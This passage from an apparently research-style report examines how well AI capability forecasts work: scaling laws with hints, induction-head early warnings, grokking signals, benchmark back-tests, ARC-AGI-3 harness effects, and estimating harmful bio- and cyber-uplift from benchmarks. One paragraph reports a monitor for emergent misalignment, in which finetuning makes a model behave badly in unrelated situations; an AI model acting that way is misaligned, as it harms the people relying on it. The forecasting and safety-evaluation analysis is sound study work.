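A forecaster can also make the test easier and leave the model unchanged. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving models hints from a worked solution. Two of its methods show the model part of the solution, either the beginning or the full text with a random share of the words hidden. In the third, a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. With enough help, even models that score near zero on the ordinary test solve some problems.

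They fit one formula to all the scores, with and without hints:

$$\hat{y} = \max\bigl(F,\ M + (A - M)\,\sigma(\beta_1 z + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\bigr).$$

Here $z$ is the logarithm of compute, $H$ is the amount of help, $F$ is the floor, and $M$ and $A$ are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast of the ordinary score.

Suppose $F$ and $M$ are 0, $A$ is 1, and the three coefficients are 2, 8 and −48. A model trained with $10^{21}$ FLOP scores 0.2% without a hint, 12% with $H = 0.5$ and 50% with $H = 0.75$. The formula also gives 50% for a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP and no hint. Increasing $H$ by 0.25 therefore has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. The forecaster estimates this equivalence from small models and assumes it stays the same for large ones.

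The strongest result used Delphi, a series of open models built for studying scaling. The teacher method, fitted to models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOP, predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. A curve fitted to the same models' ordinary scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Including models trained with up to $10^{22}$ FLOP reduced that error only to 12 points.

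This is a thousandfold increase in compute, far more than the roughly fourfold range in the finetuning study. But the result covers only one benchmark in one model family, and the forecast required several training runs at most sizes. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only one run per size, the average error over nine sets of training models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. So random differences between seeds can spoil a forecast even when hints remove the flat scores.

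They also tried the two simpler kinds of hint on several model families. The average of the two forecasts beat an ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. Their main comparison left out benchmarks on which every model in a family scored zero, because a forecast of zero would be trivially right. Those cases can still show whether a method predicts rises that never happen.

Hints can also help compare models that can't yet work as agents. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) took successful attempts by strong coding agents and found the step at which each program first passed its tests. They then asked ten models that had only been pretrained to continue from just before that step. The share of tasks each model solved within 16 tries had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the scores of the finished, post-trained models on SWE-bench Verified.

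This is useful for choosing which model to post-train. But a rank correlation depends only on order, so it would be the same whether the finished models scored between 1% and 10% or between 60% and 70%. It doesn't show how accurately the method would predict a score, or when a new model would reach a given score.

### A circuit that forms before the skill

The other approach follows a single training run and looks for an internal change that comes before the jump. The best-understood case is induction, which means copying a pattern seen earlier in the text. If a text contains the invented name "Zorn Vale" and later "Zorn", a model capable of induction predicts "Vale" next.

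*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers of attention. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends to the word before each word, so the position of "Vale" carries the information that "Zorn" came before it. In the second layer, an induction head needs that information to match the second "Zorn" to the position of "Vale" and copy the word there.

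There is also experimental evidence that the first step matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an earlier experiment in which researchers built the previous-token step directly into the attention mechanism. One-layer models then learned to use earlier context, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to do so sooner.

A forecaster can use the training settings alone to estimate when induction heads will appear in a language model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found an equation that predicts the timing from the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) and the length of text the model processes at once. Model size made no difference. But the equation gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings,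 so it can't predict how those runs will differ.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict those differences. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the random seed. The alarm went off when a measure of previous-token attention reached 0.10. Howe counted a jump when the advantage from copying repeated text reached 2 nats at two checks in a row.

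### Lead time, false alarms and coverage

Three measurements show whether an alarm works as a forecast:

- **Lead time** is the time of the jump minus the time of the alarm. It is zero if they coincide and negative if the alarm is late.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of runs without a jump in which the alarm sounds anyway.
- **Interval coverage** is the share of forecast intervals that contain the true time.

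Howe compared the previous-token alarm with one that sounded when training loss fell below a set value. Howe chose the value that worked best in hindsight, which gave the loss alarm an advantage.

| Alarm | Rank correlation with the time of the jump | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

Both alarms put the runs in almost the right order, but only the previous-token alarm gave much warning. Loss falls sharply when the model begins to copy, so the loss alarm detected a jump already in progress. In at least one run it sounded 25 steps after the jump. An alarm that always sounded at the moment of the jump would have a perfect correlation but no value as a forecast. Correlation also leaves out runs without a jump, so it can't reveal false alarms.

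The 975 steps were about 15% of the training time before the jump. The jumps occurred between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a guess of step 6,525 for every run would have been off by at most 875 steps. Forecasts based on the alarm were much narrower. Howe used 15 runs to set the width of the 90% intervals at about 300 steps, and the intervals contained the jump in all 15 of the other runs.

Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new runs with different settings. The intervals contained the jump in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. With samples this small, even 10 out of 10 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true coverage as low as 69%.

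The rule would have failed under other training changes. Halving either the batch size or the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, made the gap between alarm and jump about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the jump. Howe therefore changed the forecast to 1.19 times the alarm time, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times. This interval contained the jump in all five runs at another learning rate.

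The new rule is more robust but less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the interval runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, a width of about 1,375 steps, compared with 300 under the old rule.

### Runs in which the skill cannot form

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs that never learn the skill, so Howe included control runs in which induction could not develop. Ten used the same language without repeated passages, so the models had nothing to copy. Five used one-layer models, which can't perform the two steps induction requires.

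The previous-token alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs. Howe had expected it to go off in the ten runs without repetition, but a previous-token head would not have improved the models' predictions there, because the next word in that language could be predicted from the current one alone.

Howe then designed a language in which the previous word did help to predict the next one, with or without repetition. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400, but induction never followed. The head had formed because it helped to predict the next word even without induction.

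A stricter alarm sounded only if the previous-token head and an early sign of copying in the model's output appeared at the same check. It gave no false alarms in ten blocked runs of either language. When induction formed in the new language, the median lead time was 1,900 steps.

The simple alarm's false-alarm rate was therefore 0% with one set of controls and 100% with another. A forecaster choosing controls has to think of every other reason a network might develop the precursor. Previous words help predict the next one in ordinary text too, so the second language is probably the more realistic test. The stricter alarm had no false alarms in any of the 33 blocked runs. Even if these were a random sample of the situations a forecaster might meet, the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

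There are other reasons for caution. Howe is the preprint's only author, ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card, and recorded the predictions in a personal repository instead of with a third party. The models trained for the timing tests were tiny. The work covers a single skill, and researchers already knew its precursor. Nobody knows the precursors of most dangerous capabilities, and finding one requires a detailed understanding of how the network performs the task.

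Howe examined saved copies of larger models from three public families (Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2) and found that the previous-token head appeared before the skill in each family. This supports the order of events but not the forecasts of timing, because each set of training settings had only one run. The five Pythia models all jumped after about 2.1 billion tokens of training, as the equation based on training settings would predict. Every model learned induction, so there was no chance to observe a false alarm.

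A developer of a leading model would face the same difficulty because it would have no blocked copies of its full-size run. Howe suggests making them by removing the training data the skill depends on, which is possible in principle but expensive at that size.

Howe's tests on new runs are unusual in this field. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective. Researchers usually study a finished network, work out what to measure, and then look for it in copies saved earlier in training. By then they know that the network learned the skill, and can choose a measure that suits it.

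### Other warning signals

Much of the work on alternative signals uses grokking, in which a model learns its training examples early but solves new ones only much later. The usual example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Test accuracy stays low for thousands of steps and then rises abruptly.

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tracked how the model's probabilities for the right answers changed during training. They fitted a simple linear model to short stretches of these changes and used its error as a signal of grokking. Given one run that grokked and one that didn't, the signal would rank them correctly about 93% of the time. The table shows the results of using it as an alarm.

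| Rule for the alarm | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the normal error | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, in two stretches running | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times the normal error | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

Six of the ten alarms from the middle rule, which they had chosen in advance, were false. The lead time was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another group of seeds, the same rule detected no grokking runs at all. A better threshold may exist, but a forecaster has to choose one before knowing which runs will grok.

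The curvature of the loss surface may also give a warning. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports from earlier work that it began to rise sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking. The lead time grew as the grokking time to the power 1.27, so a run that took ten times as long to grok gave about 19 times as much warning. Under Howe's rule for induction, it would give ten times as much. Both relations must be fitted to completed runs of a similar kind before they can be used to predict a date.

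A signal can also appear without the skill. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) studies spectral entropy, which roughly measures how many independent directions a network uses. Entropy fell in all ten runs of the main experiments, but it also fell in a simpler network without attention, which never grokked. Even where grokking followed, the paper's fitted formula for its timing explained only about 54% of the variation.

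*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) used a similar measure on eight tasks, including addition, sorting and multiplication, with three levels of difficulty and six model sizes. The number of directions fell and recovered before models learned the hard tasks. On easy tasks, the fall happened at the same time as the learning, so it gave no warning. In Pythia-2.8B, the change preceded learning by about 49,000 training steps on a logical deduction test, but that test had only 26 questions.

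Billa concludes that the measure shows whether a skill is coming, but not when. The evidence for the first claim is weak. The fall happened within the first 1,000 steps for every task and model size, so it was bound to precede any skill learned much later. The models learned the task in 142 of the 144 combinations, and Billa stopped training early in one of the other two, so only one case could have revealed a false alarm.

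A warning without a date is also hard to test, because its author can always say the jump is still to come. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) make this point about sudden shifts in complex systems generally, and argue that a warning should cover a limited period so that others can check it.

Howe's own experiments on grokking produced several failures. One alarm gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs, but its warning time fell sharply when Howe changed the training method. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it produced false alarms on new runs and turned out to have been detecting Howe's changes to the training method more than the approach of grokking. On one collection of runs, no alarm gave a useful forecast while keeping the false-alarm rate below 5%.

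A monitor that appears to forecast a change may only be detecting it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The monitor uses internal measurements to estimate when the rate of such behaviour first reaches 6%. In the 24 runs where both the estimated and observed rates crossed that level, the estimate crossed it earlier in 4, at the same step in 16 and later in 4, giving a median lead time of zero.

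## How accurate have forecasts for stronger models been?

In back-tests, forecasts for stronger models have typically missed by 8 to 20 points, and the largest misses came when a new kind of model arrived. Methods that predict well among similar models can do worse than a simple average when the new model is stronger than the ones in the data.

### What a fair back-test needs

A back-test can split systems into a fitting set and a test set by date or by strength. A split by date matches the forecaster's real situation, but the newer systems may lie within the range of the older ones, as they did in Zhang, Jin and colleagues' test of compute curves. A split by strength puts every test system beyond the fitted range, but the fit can then include systems released after the ones it predicts.

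The surrogate must also use only information that existed at the time of the forecast. This is hard to guarantee when the surrogate is a language model, because its training text may contain the scores. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 written descriptions of benchmarks and asked it to predict the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The average error was 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 on results from 2025, which came after GPT-5's training data ended. Memory of published scores therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-5's accuracy.

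An error of 14.8 points is hard to judge without a baseline, meaning a simple forecast to compare it with. In this case, always predicting the overall average score gave an error of 23.0 points. For scores over time, one natural baseline is to predict the latest system's score again, and another is to extend a straight line through the past scores.

A back-test should report errors near jumps separately, because a rare jump hardly changes the average error and may leave the median unchanged. It should also include benchmarks whose scores did not jump, to reveal false alarms.

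### Weaker models are a poor guide to stronger ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they had at least 84 models' answers to every question. The methods predicted each test model's score on the whole benchmark from its answers to only 50 questions.

They split the models in two ways. In the easier test, they fitted the methods to a random 75% of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the harder one, they fitted the methods to the weakest half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in points for five of the methods.

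| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Model of question difficulty and ability (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Adjusted average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Nine of the ten more elaborate methods had errors more than 20% lower than the plain average's when forecasting similar models, but only the adjusted average still beat the plain average overall on stronger models. The method that did best on similar models had nearly three times the plain average's error on stronger ones.

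One probable reason is that a regression pulls its predictions towards the scores in its data. Suppose the weaker models average 45% with a spread of 10 points, and a score on 50 questions has a chance error of about 7 points. For models like these, the best prediction gives two thirds of the weight to the model's own answers and one third to the 45% average. The regression would then predict about 68% for a new model with a true score of 80%.

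This pull should fade as the new model answers more questions. But with 200 questions, the regression's error on stronger models fell only to 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0. So the relation between answers to individual questions and the full score probably also differs between weak and strong models.

The adjusted average, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), relies less on that relation. It uses the weaker models' results to predict how the new model will do on each question, then lowers the plain average if the 50 questions look easier than the rest and raises it if they look harder. AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks, though the gain was small. Taking the plain average of 100 questions instead of 50 reduced the error further, to 3.1 points.

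The plain average isn't available as a fallback for a future system, which has no answers to average.

### Forecasting agents a year ahead

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts that can be made without any answers from the new model. Each forecast used either training compute or release date to predict the benchmark score directly, or to predict an intermediate measure of capability that was then converted to a score with a sigmoid.

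They tried two intermediate measures. One was the first principal component of the model's benchmark scores, which is the weighted sum, among those Ruan and colleagues used, that captures the most variation between models. The other was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model's rating rises when it wins, and rises more if its opponent is highly rated.

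For the back-test, they took 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard and divided the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. They scored the predictions only for frontier models, which no earlier model (or, for compute, no model with less compute) had beaten. The table gives the root mean squared error in points, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

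| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute in both two-stage versions, probably because it also reflects improvements in methods. In Pimpale and colleagues' study, the intermediate measures improved forecasts that started from a date, whereas Krajewski and colleagues found that going through loss made forecasts worse. Krajewski and colleagues' models shared one training recipe, so compute alone already explained most of the differences between them, while Pimpale and colleagues' models came from many developers.

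The ranking of the methods is uncertain because each test period contained few frontier models. Some periods also lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that the test provides little evidence about the accuracy of longer forecasts. They did not compare the methods with a forecast of no change.

They then used release date and Elo to make real forecasts for January 2026, about 11 months ahead. They chose Elo over the more accurate principal component because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating. They made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best published scaffolds. At the time, their simple scaffold solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best public scaffold solved 62.2% with the same model.

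| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models available in January 2026. The score is 6 points below the forecast of 87%, a smaller error than the 9.5 points in the back-test. A forecast of no change from 62.2% would have been 19 points too low. The forecast of 54% can't be compared with Anthropic's score because it applied only to the researchers' own scaffold.

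Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted them mostly to models from before the rise of reasoning models. Their forecast for the best scaffolds was instead somewhat too high.

The comparison is less reassuring because the benchmark was faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed, out of the benchmark's 500. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed in September 2026.

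OpenAI found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, but Pimpale and colleagues' sigmoid levels off at 100%. Having seen problems in training raises scores, which may partly offset the effect of the faulty problems. A forecast can therefore match the score and still be wrong about how well systems fix software.

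Their date forecasts were much less precise. They expected SWE-bench Verified scores with the best scaffolds to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. On RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, their interval for matching the expert baseline ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### When a new kind of model arrives

A forecast can fail because the new model is far stronger than the old ones, or because it works differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) offers some evidence on which matters more. The study used transcripts, the full records of how each model solved a task, to compare models that all score near the top of a benchmark.

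The researchers divided model releases into half-year periods and used each period's models to predict the capabilities of the next period's models. They called a question saturated if the three strongest older models all answered it correctly. They gave the prediction methods only correct answers to these saturated questions. They then measured each new model's capability on the remaining, harder questions, using an S-shaped model of ability and difficulty like the one Ho and colleagues applied to whole benchmarks.

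The best method used a language model as a judge to compare pairs of transcripts. Its mean squared error across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that predicted every new model would have the average capability of the older ones.

The method failed badly in mathematics for the first half of 2025. The older models all predated the first wave of reasoning models in the data, while five of the eight new models were reasoning models. The mean squared error was 0.24 for the three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The judges placed every reasoning model 2.1 to 3.0 units below its measured capability.

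A difference of 2.5 units in capability is large. Suppose a question's difficulty equals a model's predicted capability and the S-curve has a slope of 1. The forecast gives the model a 50% chance of answering correctly, but if its true capability is 2.5 units higher, the actual chance is 92%.

The long reasoning text seems to explain only part of the failure. Removing it from the transcripts reduced the error to 3.37, still far above the error for ordinary models. Even this reduction could be due to chance, because there were only five reasoning models.

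In the main tests, the judge's error did not clearly increase as new models moved further beyond the strongest older one, although the other methods' errors did. This suggests that the failure in early 2025 came mostly from the change in the kind of model rather than from greater capability, though the tests were too small to rule out a moderate effect of capability.

In mathematics and science, judging also failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested, including mathematics in early 2026. The method needs the new model's transcripts, so it can only estimate the capability of models that have already been trained.

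### Extrapolating loss instead of scores

*ScAn-Bench* (September 2026) tests forecasts of loss across a larger gap in compute. Its developers trained more than a thousand language models with 16 million to 1 billion parameters, and a similar number of smaller models that match images with text. They fitted a surrogate to thousands of saved copies of these models so that other researchers could get the estimated loss of a training run without carrying it out. A hundred queries about language models take 17 seconds on a CPU, while the real runs would take about 3,500 hours on a GPU.

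The developers then used these simulated runs to test forecasting methods. For language models, each method could use runs of up to $10^{19}$ FLOP and had to predict the lowest loss achievable with 20 times as much compute. They compared a power law in compute with the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data, $E$ is the loss that remains at unlimited scale, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the runs.

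No combination of formula and method for choosing training runs was best in every case. When an adaptive search chose the runs, the longer formula was much more accurate than the power law for image-and-text models, but less accurate for language models. Averaged over all the ways of choosing runs, the longer formula predicted loss better. It did not predict the best model size reliably, because different sets of constants can fit the losses almost equally well and still imply different sizes.

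The developers left benchmark scores out of this comparison to keep it separate from what they call "the unpredictable dynamics of downstream tasks". The methods therefore disagreed about loss, before any conversion into a score, even though loss falls steadily as compute grows and is smoother than benchmark scores.

The surrogate's error also limits how well the test can distinguish between the methods. Its typical error on held-out language-model data was 0.27, well above the gap in loss between the 13- and 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Errors on individual runs may partly cancel when methods are compared, but a small difference in forecast accuracy is weak evidence that one method is better.

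### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly results can change between one forecast and the next. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so an AI agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. A harness, like a scaffold, is the software around the model. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface.

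On the Standard harness, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

In March, a forecaster had only scores close to zero to work from. Any curve fitted to them would have been almost flat, unless the forecaster assumed a rise in advance. A flat forecast would have been about 30 points too low for July and 62 points too low for September.

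By the end of July, a forecaster could have drawn a curve through two scores. The table shows what four simple rules, with time counted from late March, would have predicted for 3 September.

| Rule | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change since July | 30% | −33 points |
| Straight line | 40% | −22 points |
| Sigmoid from 0% to 100% | 66% | +3 points |
| Exponential growth | 121% | +58 points |

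Every rule except the first fit the two earlier scores exactly, so those scores gave no reason to prefer the sigmoid. A forecaster could have rejected the exponential because no score can exceed 100%, but the straight line was a reasonable choice.

The sigmoid's success also depended on a single result, Claude Opus 5's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (late July 2026) reports a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If nobody had tested Claude Opus 5 and the forecaster had used 7.8% as July's best score, the same sigmoid would have predicted about 18% for September.

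On the log-odds scale, where a sigmoid becomes a straight line, the best score rose by about 1.1 units a month until July and 1.0 a month afterwards. The three scores can therefore be explained without a break between July and September, although ARC Prize describes Astra as a "step-function change" in capability. Three scores from different models aren't enough to rule out a break.

Fitted to all three scores, the sigmoid predicts about 98% by early December. A straight line through the last two scores passes 100% in October. The two rules now give similar forecasts because the latest score is already close to 100%.

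### Separating the model from the harness

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to carry forward, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

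| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A forecaster who recorded only the model's name and its best score would miss these differences. The resulting series would rise from 30.16% in July to 99.9% in September, but 37 of the 70 points of apparent progress come from changing the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet made this mistake in its own earlier coverage, which compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% although Sol had used the Standard harness.

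OpenAI measured the harness's effect on a single model. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. Sol gained 25 points, compared with about 36 for Astra at maximum effort. The two comparisons used different sets of games, but they suggest that a forecaster can't convert scores between the two harnesses by adding a fixed number of points.

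Better harnesses can also reveal abilities in models that are already available. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the Standard harness, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. The Standard series is the right one for comparing models, but it understates what the same models can achieve with better software. A forecaster needs to decide whether to predict Standard scores or results with better harnesses, and to keep the two series separate.

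### Gaps in the public record

A back-test can't be more reliable than the scores it uses. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public data could not support the planned analysis, and instead audited the record up to August 2026. The audit used 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight.

Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open systems had compute figures, but none had a time horizon from METR, the length of task that a system completes half the time. Only seven systems had both, so a forecaster relating compute to time horizons has just seven data points, none from 2026.

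Costa, the preprint's only author, chose the systems by hand, so these shares don't describe all AI models. The missing figures are missing because developers of closed models have stopped publishing them, so a curve fitted to the remaining systems may not apply to the leading ones.

Changes to a test can also look like changes in progress. METR replaced the first version of its task set, and seven systems in Costa's sample have results on both versions. Costa fitted

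$$\log_2(\text{new horizon}) = a + 1.206\,\log_2(\text{old horizon}).$$

A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor, leaving the growth rate unchanged. The estimated slope is 1.206, so a fourfold increase on the old version becomes a 5.3-fold increase on the new one. The slope's 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39 puts that increase between 4.1-fold and 6.9-fold. A forecast made on the old version could therefore appear to have underestimated growth after the revision, even if the systems had improved exactly as predicted.

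The relationship between scores on two tests can also depend on the scale. For six systems tested on both MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 1.31 in percentage points but 0.98 in log-odds. Differences between systems therefore seem to grow on MMLU-Pro when measured in percentage points, but in log-odds all the scores seem to shift by a similar amount. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take 23 to 31 systems with results on both tests.

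METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. A mistake in its tasks or methods could affect many of them in the same direction, so they amount to far fewer than 52 independent tests of a forecast.

Even the published scores of finished models can change. TNW reports that OpenAI altered five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it. One rival model's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks tasks as incorrect if a model did not produce complete output. A system that finishes only half the tasks and solves 80% of those would therefore score 40%. A back-test needs a dated copy of every score, along with the harness, settings and test version.

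### Running out of hard tasks

METR's time horizons have another problem at the top of their range. METR gives each task a length, based on how long it takes a skilled person, and fits an S-shaped curve to a system's successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. To locate that point, METR needs tasks long enough for the system to fail often.

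In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

An invented example shows how much can depend on a few tasks. Suppose a system solves nearly every task shorter than 16 hours, and the test has only five longer tasks, each about 24 hours long. Suppose also that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The horizon implied by the five tasks is then 24 hours multiplied by the odds of success on them.

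| Long tasks solved | Odds of success | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.67 | 16 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 1.5 | 36 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 96 hours |

One additional success more than doubles the estimate. If one forecaster had predicted a horizon of 20 hours and another 80, this test could not show which was right.

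## When can a forecast settle whether a safety threshold is near?

A forecast can justify delaying a direct test only if the chance that the system has crossed the threshold is small enough, given the harm a missed crossing would cause. That chance has to account for a possible sudden change in the trend that the fitted curve doesn't capture. A forecast can more easily justify testing now or preparing safeguards early, because a modest chance of crossing is enough.

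### Predicting harmful uplift from benchmarks

Many safety thresholds concern what people could do with a system's help, which ordinary benchmarks do not measure. Vaccaro and colleagues define harmful capability uplift as

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}},$$

where HAI is how well people perform a task with the AI system and H is how well they perform it with only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. A ratio of 1 means that the system adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means that people perform five times as well with it.

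Measuring the ratio takes a trial with human participants. For new versions of a model, they propose estimating it from $n$ benchmark scores instead:

$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n.$$

Each coefficient $\beta_i$ is the change in uplift per extra point on benchmark $i$. Developers would still run human trials as spot checks and whenever the forecast uplift passed a set level. The benchmarks would depend on the danger. They might include graduate-level biology exams for biological weapons, and programming tests and exercises in exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks.

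In the regression, each benchmark point adds the same uplift at every level, and there is no term for a break in the trend. Suppose the line fitted to a single benchmark gives an uplift of 1.5 at a score of 50%, 2.5 at 75% and 3.5 at 100%. If the developer has decided to run a human trial when the forecast reaches 5, no benchmark score can trigger one. Using a latent capability instead of the percentage would remove this ceiling, but the forecaster would still be assuming a straight line.

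There are also very few results to fit. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, but only five report ratios, nine in total, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern, so a forecast of that level would extrapolate to twice the highest reported ratio.

The nine ratios come from several tasks, including planning an attack and reconstructing a virus. Only three are for the virus task, one for each of three Claude models (1.32, 1.82 and 1.97). A regression with a constant and two benchmarks would almost always fit three ratios exactly, even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with biology. The measurements are also noisy. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported an uplift of 2.1 on drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon, and a later study reported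 1.5 for the same model and task.

More studies would help, but researchers can't ask participants to build a real weapon, so they have to use a safe task that resembles the dangerous one. In an appendix, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a safe task if uplift on it correlates at 0.25 or higher with uplift on the dangerous task. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous task, so an accurate forecast for the safe task could be a poor one for the dangerous task.

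### A ratio can jump by itself

The uplift ratio also has a discontinuity where nobody can do the task unaided. If 10% of people succeed with the AI system and none succeed without it, the ratio is 10% divided by zero, which is undefined.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 9 points |
| 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 9.9 points |
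| 0% | 10% | infinite | 10 points |

Between the last two rows, the difference hardly changes but the ratio goes from 100 to infinity. The ratio also jumps if the unaided rate is zero and the assisted rate rises smoothly from zero, going from undefined to infinite at the first assisted success.

Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag" that needs the closest scrutiny. That is reasonable for an alarm, but a regression can't use an infinite value. Leaving these results out would remove the most worrying cases. Small trials can also produce infinite ratios by chance, when nobody in the control group succeeds. If 2% of people would succeed unaided, a control group of 10 has an 82% chance of containing no successes, and a group of 30 has a 55% chance.

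A forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting the two success rates separately or predicting their difference. The problem matters less when researchers score participants' work on a graded scale, as several of the published studies did, because those without aid usually earn some points.

### When does a direct test pay?

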